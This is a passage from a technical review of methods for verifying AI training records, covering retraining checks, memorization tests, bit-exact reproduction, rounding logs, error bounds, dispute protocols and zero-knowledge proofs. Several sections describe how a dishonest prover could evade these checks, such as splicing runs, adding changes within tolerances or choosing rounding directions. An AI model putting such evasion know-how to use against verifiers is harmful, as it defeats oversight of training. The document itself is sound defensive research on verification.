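The first experiment tested whether retraining could expose undeclared data. In one segment (the first, the tenth or the last), the prover secretly trained on extra text, either 50 percent more web text like the declared data or 5 percent more text in the form of code from GitHub. The verifier then retrained the segment on the declared data only. In both cases, the recorded weights were clearly further from the retrained weights than honest reruns were from one another. The same was true of a smaller language model, with 70 million parameters, when the extra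 text was similar to the declared data and amounted to only 3 percent.

These additions contain a lot of text despite being small percentages. Five percent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, or a few hundred books, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining would detect the addition of a single document. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

The cheap test relies on the way language models briefly overfit to what they have just read. For each text, the verifier computes

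memorization = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

Held-out texts are ones the prover set aside from training. Memorization of a segment's texts jumps at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly fades. If a checkpoint shows no jump for the data that supposedly led to it, something is wrong with the record. This check exposed a record with made-up checkpoints between two real ones, although its validation loss looked normal. In a record spliced from two runs, memorization of earlier segments ended abruptly at the splice.

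The same effect gives an estimate of how much declared data the prover left out. The verifier measures the jump in memorization for a sample of held-out texts and notes the level below which the lowest tenth of them fall. Few texts that the model really trained on should fall below this level. If the prover skipped a share κ of the declared texts, the skipped ones behave like held-out texts, and about a tenth of them fall below it. So

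share of declared texts below the level ≥ κ × 0.1

and dividing the measured share by 0.1 gives an upper limit on κ. If 0.5 percent of the declared texts are below the level, for example, at most 5 percent are missing. If half the texts were missing, at least 5 percent would be below it, and the limit would be at least 50 percent. A high limit doesn't prove that data is missing, because honest training might also produce it, but it tells the verifier which segments to retrain.

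Choi and colleagues ran the test with 5, 50 and 95 percent of a segment's data missing. Checking 1 percent of the texts was enough to consistently distinguish even the 5 percent case from honest training. The test also gave tight limits for honest training of models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the model with 70 million. The effect grows with model size, which is encouraging for use on large models. It weakens towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

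The verifier computes the loss on 1 percent of each segment's texts at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of held-out texts and of texts from the whole dataset. The number of loss computations is therefore 4 percent of the number of training examples. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step on the same text, so the total is about 1.3 percent of the compute used for training.

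The test can't reveal added data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to look for. It also missed added sequences when *Training Witnesses* compared the test with newer methods in 2026. The verifier can therefore detect undeclared data only by retraining the segment that used it.

### Random segments or the largest updates

Jia and colleagues had the verifier rerun the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because a false record must connect its starting weights to its final ones, and joining two unrelated runs requires a large jump. The GPT-2 experiments supported this reasoning, since both the splice and the segments with added data produced spikes in the distance between checkpoints.

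Used alone, though, this rule has serious weaknesses. The prover has the same record as the verifier and can work out in advance which segments the verifier will check. A prover who skips work makes the updates smaller, so the verifier would check the wrong segments. If the prover adds data to every segment, all the displacements grow and none stands out. Choi and colleagues therefore had the verifier retrain every segment that looked unusual and some random ones.

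Random draws, by contrast, easily miss a single false segment. With 29 draws from 1,000 segments, the chance of including a single spliced segment is 2.9 percent. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls low-compute tests on all segments a more viable defense against splicing.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, measured what a verifier gains by checking unusual steps first. Their system checks fine-tuning, in which a provider adapts an existing language model to a customer's data. It ranks all steps by how far the change in loss and the size of the update are from their typical values, in either direction. The verifier uses some of its checks on the highest-ranked group and picks the rest at random from the remaining steps. The ranking affects only which steps are checked, and a step fails only if re-execution contradicts the record.

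Suppose 5 of 200 steps are false and the verifier can check 10. By their formulas, purely random draws include at least one false step 23 percent of the time. If the verifier instead draws 5 from the 20 most unusual steps and 5 from the rest, the chance is 65 percent when three of the false steps are among those 20, and 12 percent when none are.

Both situations occurred in fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. When the provider used a wrong learning rate in some steps, 9 of the 15 false steps were in the unusual group. When it skipped updates, only 1 of 15 was. Xia and colleagues then calculated how many checks each method needed for a 90 percent chance of finding a false step, and timed the audits on a smaller model. Compared with random draws, checking unusual steps first cut the time by 49 and 67 percent in two cases with wrong learning rates, but took 38 percent longer in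 a case where the ranking missed all the false steps.

A real verifier couldn't rely on these savings, because the researchers used their knowledge of which steps were false to set the number of checks. The provider also reports the figures behind the ranking and could smooth them. The safest approach is probably to make enough random checks to reach the desired detection rate, and to check unusual segments in addition.

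### Judging a record without its training data

Re-execution requires the training data, which a company may be unable to share for legal reasons. Chang, Jiang and colleagues designed a test for ownership disputes that doesn't need the data. Each party that claims the model gives the verifier a record containing its checkpoints and training program. The verifier uses each record to construct a small set of artificial pictures that would move the weights along the recorded path if used for training. It then trains new networks on these pictures, tests them on real ones, and decides in favor of the party whose pictures lead to the highest accuracy. Pictures from an honest record should make better training material than those from a forged one, because training on real data leaves traces of that data in the path of the weights.

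The experiments compared an honest record with seven forged ones, for three networks on each of two collections of pictures. When the verifier constructed the largest set of pictures (500 or 1,000), the honest record's accuracy was always higher, at 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With fewer pictures, a forgery sometimes had higher accuracy. For the smallest network on the simpler collection, the honest record's accuracy with 100 pictures was 0.54 times that of the best forgery. The most convincing forgeries usually came from real training that steered the weights towards the stolen model.

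The margin tended to grow with larger networks and more varied pictures, but a lead of 7 percent, averaged over three newly trained networks, is weak evidence for a court. The experiments did not include language models. The method always ranks one participant first, so it works only if the true owner takes part. A regulator with only one record from one developer would learn nothing from the ranking.

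### Opponents who know the check

Most of the forgers in these experiments did not try to evade the check. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of fabricating a run, and none of the forgeries that others have designed to pass re-execution. Choi and colleagues say that their list of false records is not exhaustive, and that combining several might defeat defenses that work against each one separately. They did not test the known forgeries that use specially chosen starting weights or artificial data, and relied on the seed derived from the dataset to rule those out.

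Su and colleagues first tested their gradient comparison against ordinary shortcuts on four models, including the language model Qwen3-4B and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed in lower precision than declared, or altered the input data. In each test, 200 of 1,000 segments were false. The verifier checked all 1,000, caught every false one and rejected no honest one. In false single-step segments, the gradient differences were typically between 700 and 2 million times the permitted limits, so they were easy to detect.

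In the next experiment, the provider knew the full rule and tried to change selected predictions, going as far as it could without failing the check. Without any check, it changed 86 of 100 selected predictions in Qwen3-4B and all of them in an image classifier (ResNet-152) and a text classifier (BERT-large). Under the gradient rule, it changed none. Under the memorization test of Choi and colleagues, it still changed 86 in Qwen3-4B.

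The results for plain l2 distance between weights depended on segment length. The table gives the share of selected predictions that the provider changed while passing the l2 check.

| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The verifier has to allow a larger distance over longer segments, so the provider can make larger changes without being detected. The gradient rule let no changes through even at 2,000 steps.

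Three features of the experiment affect how far these figures generalize. The experiment used predictions where the model already gave a second answer almost the same probability, so a small push was enough to change the answer. This makes the l2 check look worse than it would on an average prediction, and the gradient rule's success more impressive. However, the provider always pushed along the gradient that favored its chosen answer and varied only the strength. It did not search for changes that the gradient rule can hardly detect, such as those in directions where the loss on the checked batch is flat. In Qwen3-4B, training also changed only about 25 million of the 4 billion parameters.

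*Training Witnesses* tests a different defense, in which a program on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the weights at every update. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors to get a much smaller matrix, then hashes the result to make the fingerprint. Almost any change to only a few weights alters the fingerprint, so a cheater has to change many weights or falsify the update itself. The program also replays a random 1 percent of the updates.

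Detection rates closely matched the predictions from random sampling in experiments with added, removed and substituted data. When the program replays 1 percent of updates, at least 299 updates must be altered for a 95 percent chance of detection. The experiments spread the altered data evenly over training, which makes it easier for random sampling to detect, but a change confined to a single update would go undetected 99 percent of the time.

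In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the vectors used for the fingerprint and tried to change how a finished model with 100 million parameters behaved on chosen texts, without changing its fingerprint or its ordinary behavior. Every modified model shown in the results failed the fingerprint check at a relative tolerance of 0.00001. The test covered only one method of attack on one small model, and the attack altered the weights after training instead of falsifying the training itself. The practical version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs in disguised form on the trainer's own computer.

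## Engineering experiments: retraining that matches bit for bit

A prover can skip steps or slightly change a prediction without failing a distance check because the check tolerates small differences. If an honest rerun reproduces every bit of the recorded weights, the verifier can set the tolerance δ to zero and accept only exact matches. Engineers have found several ways to achieve this, and the one a verifier needs depends mostly on whether it has the same type of chip as the prover.

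### When both sides have the same type of chip

With one type of chip and fixed software, most routines add numbers in the same order every time. The usual exceptions are routines in which many threads add to a shared total as they finish. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models repeatedly with ordinary software and no special settings. The results were bit-identical whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same, except for some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced those differences to a routine with shared totals.

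Those models were already trained and in use. Training has more of these routines, mostly in the backward pass, which computes the gradient at each step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its large language model, describes how engineers removed them. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, many processors on a chip contribute to the same gradient entries. DeepSeek gave each processor its own buffer and added up the buffers in a fixed order. The report describes the overhead of its deterministic routines as minimal.

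A less careful fix can be expensive. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention routine, has a deterministic mode in which processors wait for their turn to add. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, found that this mode reduced the speed of the attention layers' backward pass by up to 37.9 percent on NVIDIA H800 chips. They attribute the loss to poor scheduling. Suppose three processors each have to add something to the totals A, B and C. If all three start with A, two of them have to wait. One of the new schedules staggers the work instead:

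| | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | A | B | C |
| Second turn | B | C | A |
| Third turn | C | A | B |

Processors 1, 3 and 2 always add to total A in that order, and no processor waits. Such schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 28 percent faster. Even if the largest gain applied where the loss was largest, the routine would run at about 80 percent of its nondeterministic speed. Attention is just one part of training, and the new schedules sped up a whole block of the network by only about 5 percent on average.

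Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't have to be slow in principle. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds of parallel additions, and the order is still fixed. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, built this pairwise order into a compiler for GPU programs. In tests on two types of NVIDIA chip, 19 of 27 routines came within 10 percent of the speed they reach when the order is not fixed, and some were faster.

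It also helps to change only the routines that cause the problem. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that replacing one such routine in a small medical network added about 1 percent to training time. It puts the cost of the global deterministic setting in PyTorch, the standard software library for training neural networks, at 20 to 30 percent. (In the 2021 proof-of-learning experiments, PyTorch's deterministic operations slowed training and still left large differences between runs.)

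These methods work on fairly large models. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps of language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. They also measured how accurately the two smaller models predicted held-out text, and the results were within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary 16-bit training. But each run lasted only 300 steps, which is a much easier test than months of pretraining on thousands of chips.

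### Rounding logs

A verifier often doesn't have the prover's type of chip. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues showed how two parties with different chips can get identical weights. Both parties compute in 64 bits and round every intermediate result to 32 bits. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits of a result, so the rounding should remove them before they grow.

Rounding almost works. It removes a small difference between two values if both are on the same side of the midpoint between neighboring representable numbers, but enlarges the difference if they are on opposite sides. One of the paper's examples adds a = 10.02, b = 13.162813186645508 and c = 0.2 in 32 bits, then rounds the sum to 16 bits. The nearest 16-bit numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, with midpoint 23.3828125.

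| Order of addition | Result in 32 bits | Rounded to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (a + c) + b | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The second sum falls exactly on the midpoint, and the floating-point standard rounds such ties to the neighbor whose last binary digit is 0. The two results differed by 0.0000019 before rounding and by 0.0156 afterwards, which is 8,192 times as much. If one party's chip uses the first order and the other's uses the second, their training runs diverge at this point.

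Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer keep a log:

1. After every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, the trainer rounds the 64-bit results to 32 bits.
2. For each value, the trainer records "up", "down" or "ignore".
3. The auditor repeats the computation with the log at hand. Where the log has "up" but the auditor's own value would round down, the auditor rounds up instead, and the other way round for "down".

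In the example, the auditor gets 23.3828125, finds "up" in the log, and continues with 23.390625 as the trainer did.

The trainer needs the "ignore" entries because copying a direction can also create an error. Suppose the trainer gets 23.3749999 and rounds it up to 23.375, while the auditor gets 23.3750001 and rounds it down to 23.375. If the auditor copied the trainer's "up", it would round up to 23.390625 instead, and the two would no longer match. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the value is further than a threshold from the number it rounds to. In the experiments, a threshold of just over a quarter of the gap between neighboring numbers was enough.

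With the log, the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for both ResNet-50 and GPT-2, on every pairing of the three chip types. Rounding without the log did not reproduce them exactly. Per training step, the auditor needed only about 25 of the log's 456 million entries for ResNet-50 and 21 of 92 million for GPT-2.

The trainer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need, so it has to store all of them. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 combinations and fit into one byte, which can hold 256 values. After further compression, the log takes 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. At that rate, the whole ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would produce 7.5 terabytes of logs, while the network's weights take up 92 megabytes.

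A ResNet-50 step took the trainer 28 seconds instead of 24, and a GPT-2 step took 11 seconds instead of 8. The auditor needed 31 and 13.5 seconds, respectively. These figures probably understate the slowdown, because the baseline is the same process without rounding and disk writes. It therefore seems to include 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on many chips than the formats developers normally use.

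Rounding more coarsely leaves fewer midpoints to straddle. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped five more binary digits, the auditor needed no corrections, and the finished model was about as good. The log may still be needed, because one straddled midpoint anywhere in a run breaks the match, and an average of zero corrections per step in a test doesn't rule that out.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom, because the auditor follows it. Wherever both parties' values are close to a midpoint, either rounding direction is legitimate, so with n such places the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all of these models come from the declared data and settings, and that chip noise moves the final weights much less than a different data order does (an l2 distance of 1.1 compared with 133). But that comparison is about accidental noise. A trainer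 who chose the directions deliberately might achieve more with the same distance, and the paper leaves this question open.

The published correction rule also doesn't check whether the auditor's own value is near a midpoint, so a false entry could cause a shift of one unit in the last digit in values that aren't. An auditor should refuse such corrections.

### Fixed-order operators

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, do without a log by making every chip add in the same order. Their library, RepOps, replaces the standard routines for neural networks. In a matrix multiplication C = AB, each entry of the result is a sum:

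C[i,j] = A[i,1]·B[1,j] + A[i,2]·B[2,j] + … + A[i,K]·B[K,j]

The entries don't depend on one another, so a chip can compute many of them at once and in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the terms from first to last. A chip with more processors works on more entries at a time, but every sum comes out the same. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

Arun and colleagues compared its speed with that of PyTorch on several NVIDIA chips:

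| Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100 | 312% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion) | T4 | 374% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion) | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model (8 billion) | A100 | 126% |

The slowdown is greatest for small matrices, which have too few entries to use the whole chip. Multiplying 256 by 256 matrices took about three times as long as in PyTorch. For large matrices, the extra time settled at about 35 percent on the T4 and 60 to 70 percent on another chip, the RTX 3090.

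The slowdown would be larger when measured against the way developers normally train. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, because it relies on chips that follow the floating-point standard, and fewer chips do so in 16-bit formats. Developers train most large models in 16-bit or shorter formats on the chips' matrix units, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. Badash and colleagues say these units are at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose cores for some calculations. The matrix units add in an order built into the hardware, so a method that must add strictly from first to last can't use them.

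RepOps also ran on only one chip at a time. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes exact pretraining on several machines, with a fixed order for the sums that combine their gradients. On six machines, training took about five times as long as with PyTorch. That comparison excludes the time spent hashing the full state of the run, which was about 6 seconds per hash. Pretraining took 27.8 days in total, and if the same ratio held throughout, PyTorch would have finished in less than six days.

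### Imitating the prover's chip

A verifier can also imitate the prover's arithmetic in software instead of changing it. NVIDIA doesn't publish exactly how its matrix units add, so Badash and colleagues worked it out for their system, Hawkeye. They tested the units with inputs chosen to reveal one property at a time.

One test measures how many digits a unit keeps by having it add 1, −1 and a tiny number. The exact answer is the tiny number, but the unit first lines up all the terms with the largest one and drops any digits that don't fit. On Ampere, the chip generation that includes the A100, the unit returned 2⁻²⁴ correctly but returned 0 when the tiny number was 2⁻²⁵. When the tiny number was 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, it returned 2⁻²⁴. The standard's usual rounding rule would have given 2⁻²³, so the unit must cut off extra digits instead of rounding.

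The researchers also tested which terms the unit adds together. They put large numbers that cancel one another in some positions and small numbers in the others. If the large numbers do not affect the result, the unit must have added them separately, before adding the small numbers. Otherwise, the small numbers would lose digits when the unit aligned them with the large ones.

Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total, then add the next eight to the result. The later Hopper chips add all 16 products and the running total in one operation, and keep one more binary digit. A simulator built from these findings runs on an ordinary processor and matched the chips on all 100,000 randomly generated multiplications of 16-by-16 blocks.

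This method doesn't slow the prover down, and the verifier only has to know which chip the prover used. The simulator is slow, but Badash and colleagues consider that acceptable because an auditor has to reproduce a computation only once. Their reasoning holds for a few sampled operations, but not for a whole training run.

The matrices in a language model are far larger than 16 by 16, so the result also depends on how the software divides them into blocks. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, is closed source, but Yang and colleagues reconstructed its order of addition and wrote routines that matched it bit for bit on three recent types of chip, apart from cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They also list a few parameters that determine the result, such as where the library splits a long sum into parts. A prover could record these parameters without showing the verifier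 the rest of its code.

Cankaya used a program on an ordinary processor to predict every bit of the intermediate results that Qwen3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, produced during inference on four types of NVIDIA chip. Most of the tests covered single layers, but one covered a full pass through the model. The program had to copy the chips' shortcuts for functions such as exponentials, which required a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's answer for every possible 32-bit input.

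Nobody appears to have published the same for a training step. That would also require imitating the backward pass, the optimizer and the sums across chips. Badash and colleagues leave even integrating their simulator into a full model for future work.

### What a verifier gains from exactness

When reruns are exact, the verifier can hash ŵ and compare the result with the prover's hash of w'. It no longer has to calibrate a tolerance, and ordinary chip noise can't cause false rejections. A segment with even one skipped step fails. The substitute batches that Suliman and colleagues constructed, whose gradients differ from the real ones only by rounding, should also fail. The verifier still learns nothing about segments it doesn't rerun.

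Exact hashes also let a referee settle disputes with little compute. Suppose a trainer and an auditor start from the same weights but have different ones after 78,000 steps. They compare their hashes for step 39,000. If the hashes match, they search the second half of the run for the step where their results diverge. Otherwise, they search the first half. They keep halving the search in this way, and after 17 rounds they have found a single step that they both start from the same weights but finish with different ones. A referee without enough compute to repeat the whole run can repeat that step.

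Srivastava and colleagues use this search by halves. Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds, partly because hashing after every step is slow. For an 8-billion-parameter model with its optimizer state, one hash took them about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. In their protocol, each party saves N checkpoints and sends the referee all their hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs, and the parties rerun only the segment before it, this time with N checkpoints inside that segment. With N = 20, four rounds are enough for 160,000 steps. The share of training that each party has to rerun is at most

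1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

which is 5.3 percent for N = 20 and 1 percent for N = 100. In exchange, storage for the 8-billion-parameter model grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

A single step of a large model may still be too much for the referee, so the protocol continues inside the step. A training step is a known sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. Both parties hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee looks for the first operation where their records differ:

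- If the parties recorded different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the model that the client specified.
- If they recorded different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation. The parties agree on both, so the hash recorded there shows who is right.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats the operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. To stop a party from changing its account halfway through, they define the hash of a checkpoint as the root of a Merkle tree over all the operation records of the step before it.

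The referee accepts the correct result if at least one party is honest. If all of them are dishonest, it accepts a wrong one. The client also pays for the training at least twice, since at least two parties have to run it. A regulator could act as the second party, but would then need enough computing power to repeat the run.

A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a faulty chip or the wrong software version can also cause one. But the search narrows the dispute to one operation that anyone with the right software can repeat.

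### Can a whole training system stay exact?

Critics object that exact replay fails if any one component is nondeterministic, whether that is the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, a custom routine or the data loading. Much of this software is closed, and any update can break exactness without anyone noticing. Requiring exactness of all training would slow down honest developers as much as dishonest ones and give both a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips.

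There is good evidence that exact matches are fragile. Srivastava and colleagues had to work around a random number generator in GPT-2 that gave the same numbers on five types of chip only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that a driver update can change the last digits of a result even when the program stays the same, and that PyTorch guarantees determinism only within one release on one platform.

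Changing the number of chips can also prevent a bit-for-bit match. *Zephon* (2026) describes a data-loading system that supplies the same batches whether training runs on 8, 16, 32 or 64 chips. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model from the same starting checkpoint, in 32-bit arithmetic and with all of NVIDIA's deterministic options on. The loss curves for different numbers of chips were close but not identical. A verifier with fewer chips than the prover would therefore also have to reproduce how the prover divided its sums.

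Some engineers still put speed ahead of exact reproducibility. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication*, a 2026 paper on faster communication between chips, left deterministic routines off because they would have changed the timings it measured. Without them, two ordinary runs of a 30-billion-parameter model differed by up to 1.12 percent in their smoothed loss.

But developers also have their own reasons to want determinism. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it makes it easier to find hardware and software faults and to trace sudden jumps in the loss. It also helps in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another trains on them. If the two compute different probabilities for the same word, training optimizes for a slightly different goal than intended. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents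 routines that make the two programs agree bit for bit. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, write that industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard practice. If so, developers would take on part of the burden even without a verifier.

Software updates are also less of a problem than the objection suggests, because a data center doesn't have to freeze all its software. Cankaya found that major library updates changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, so the verifier needs the version that the prover used for the segment being checked. The prover can still upgrade between segments if it records the change and keeps the old version available.

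Estimates of the slowdown vary partly because they measure different things. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that give a language model's user the same answer however many other requests the chip is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) estimates a throughput loss of about 61.5 percent, while Yang and colleagues estimate about 20 percent for matrix multiplication alone. A verifier doesn't need such routines if the prover records the batch size, which adds one number per pass through the model.

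The objection is therefore weak when the verifier can use the prover's type of chip and divide the work the same way, because a well-implemented fixed order then slows training only a little. It is much stronger when the verifier wants exact results on any hardware, because forcing a common order of arithmetic made training take 1.7 to 5 times as long in most tests. Imitating the prover's chip would avoid that slowdown, but researchers have so far shown this only for single multiplications and for running trained models.

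## Bounds on rounding error and cryptographic proofs

A verifier that can't reproduce the prover's arithmetic bit for bit has two alternatives to setting one loose tolerance on the weights at the end of a segment. It can check each operation separately, such as a matrix multiplication, and allow only as much error as rounding could cause there. Or it can ask the prover for a cryptographic proof that the training steps are correct, which lets it check the training without seeing the data. However, most such proofs are about a slightly different computation from the one that ran on the chips.

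### How far rounding can move a sum

The floating-point standard limits the error of each addition. With 32-bit numbers, the result is within a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, of the exact one. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions. If every rounding error pushes the total the same way, then

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 terms, γ is about 0.00024. No chip that follows the standard can exceed this limit, whatever order it adds in. (Two honest chips can err in opposite directions, so their results can differ by twice as much.)

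In practice the errors rarely all push the same way. If they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, most of them cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of additions:

√4,095 × u ≈ 0.000004

This is 64 times smaller than the guaranteed limit. Both figures are relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be much larger than the absolute value of the sum itself. For example, if each of the 4,096 terms is 1 or −1 at random, the absolute values add up to 4,096, but the sum is typically only about 64 away from zero. The guaranteed limit then allows an error of 1, which is 1.6 percent of 64, while random errors would come to about 0.016, or 0.02 percent.

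*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) bases a verification system on limits of this kind. It multiplies the random-error figure by four, which gives 0.000015 for 4,096 terms and covers at least 99.93 percent of sums. In a matrix product with a million entries, several hundred honest entries could still exceed the limit. The figure is also valid only if the errors aren't biased in one direction. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix units cut off surplus digits instead of rounding them, which biases results towards zero, so the random-error limit isn't justified for those units.

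An operation such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, has several steps. For each step, TAO adds the step's own rounding error to the errors from earlier steps, scaled by how much they affect the step's result. TAO accumulates errors this way only within a single operation, because carrying worst-case errors through a deep network would soon make the bound too large to be useful.

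### Measured limits and single-operation disputes

Yao and colleagues also measured how much honest results differ. They ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of NVIDIA chip and compared every operation's output between each pair of chips. For each operation, they set limits on the percentiles of the differences, as Su and colleagues do for gradients. They set these limits at three times the largest values they had measured. For the two language models they tested, typical measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

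The provider of a model publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, together with the measured limits. For each job, it then publishes a hash of the input and output. Anyone can rerun the job and challenge the result during a set period. To find the faulty operation, the provider cuts the model into consecutive slices and commits to the results at each boundary. The challenger recomputes the slices and picks the first one whose output is outside the measured limits. The two parties then divide that slice in the same way, until one operation is left. This resembles the search for the first diverging step in exact retraining, but the parties check results against limits rather than comparing hashes, because their numbers always differ slightly.

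For BERT-large, this took about 11 rounds with two slices per round and about 3 rounds with twelve. Across four models, a challenger needed between 0.39 and 1.24 times the compute of running the model once.

If a result is outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses the dispute. If it is inside that limit but outside the measured limits, a committee reruns the operation and votes, which only works if most of the committee is honest. The committee starts from the provider's recorded inputs, so noise from earlier operations doesn't count against an honest provider.

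The researchers then attacked their own system. The attacker knew all the limits and altered intermediate results throughout the model, trying to change its answer without exceeding any of them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with ranges across five groups of target answers, from those the model was already fairly likely to give to those it was very unlikely to give.

| Limits on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
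|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |
| Random-error | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits still stopped every attack when loosened threefold. A guaranteed limit protects honest providers but can let an attacker change more than half of the easier answers. TAO therefore needs the committee, even though a committee gives weaker assurance than a theorem.

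The system raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, and at that rate false alarms would accumulate over many checked training steps.

All of these tests ran finished models in 32-bit arithmetic. Yao and colleagues mention training only as an extension. The parties would first find the earliest faulty step, then the faulty operation within it. They would also need limits for the backward pass and the optimizer, and might have to recalibrate them during a run as the size of the gradients changes. The prover would have to produce the intermediate results of any step on demand. It can't store them all for a long run, so it would have to recreate them exactly, which requires deterministic training on its own chips. TAO already uses deterministic settings for running models, which slows them by 0.3 percent. The tolerance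 in this scheme therefore covers only differences between the prover's chips and the verifier's.

Yao and colleagues found that errors stayed roughly constant from a model's first operation to its last, at around 0.000001 to 0.00001. In training, small deviations also change every later step. Checking each operation against its recorded inputs keeps ordinary rounding error from building up in the comparison, but it doesn't stop a dishonest prover from adding a small change, within the tolerance, to thousands of operations in every step. These changes would be far smaller than a tolerance on whole segments would permit. It is unknown whether they could still add up to something harmful over a training run.

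### Statistical checks on a finished model's outputs

DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, checks the text a language model produces. The model scores every candidate for the next token, and the program adds random noise to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. A provider and a verifier who use the same random seed add the same noise, so they should nearly always choose the same token. In the experiments, they agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens.

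Where they disagree, the verifier calculates

shortfall = total of the verifier's own choice − total of the provider's choice

using its own scores for both. A shortfall of 0.002 suggests a near tie that rounding tipped the other way. A shortfall of 3 suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the shortfall over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on every type of chip it considers acceptable.

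With 300 tokens, this method separated honest providers from ones that had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, with a detection score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A variant that compares compressed internal values needed only two tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different chips. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the differences between A100 and H200 chips partly hid a change from 1.0 to 1.1 in the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

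Some of this would carry over to training. A verifier can share the prover's seeds, calibrate on a pool of honest machines, and combine weak evidence from many single steps. That should expose a prover who used lower precision or a wrong learning rate throughout, even if no single step looked suspicious.

But DiFR has two advantages that verifying training lacks. First, choosing a token discards most of the noise, because a tiny difference in scores usually doesn't change which token is chosen, whereas a training step keeps the noise in the weights and passes it on. Second, the verifier feeds the provider's own text back into the model, so one odd token doesn't spoil the comparison for the next. In training, the verifier can restart from the prover's own state only at steps where the prover saved a checkpoint, and errors compound between checkpoints. Averaging is also weaker for training,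 because an attacker may need only one planted batch, and a single bad step among thousands would hardly change the average.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. The prover commits to its data and weights, writes the training step as a long list of equations, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier doesn't need the data or the chips that repeating the training would require.

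Many of these systems rely on a procedure called sum-check, since each entry of a matrix product is a sum. Take g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 11 when x and y each run over 0 and 1:

1. The prover adds up the terms over y only and sends the result, 7x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The line gives 37 there, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
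3. The prover sends g(5, y) = 15y + 11. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and checks a single value: g(5, 4) = 71, and 15 × 4 + 11 = 71.

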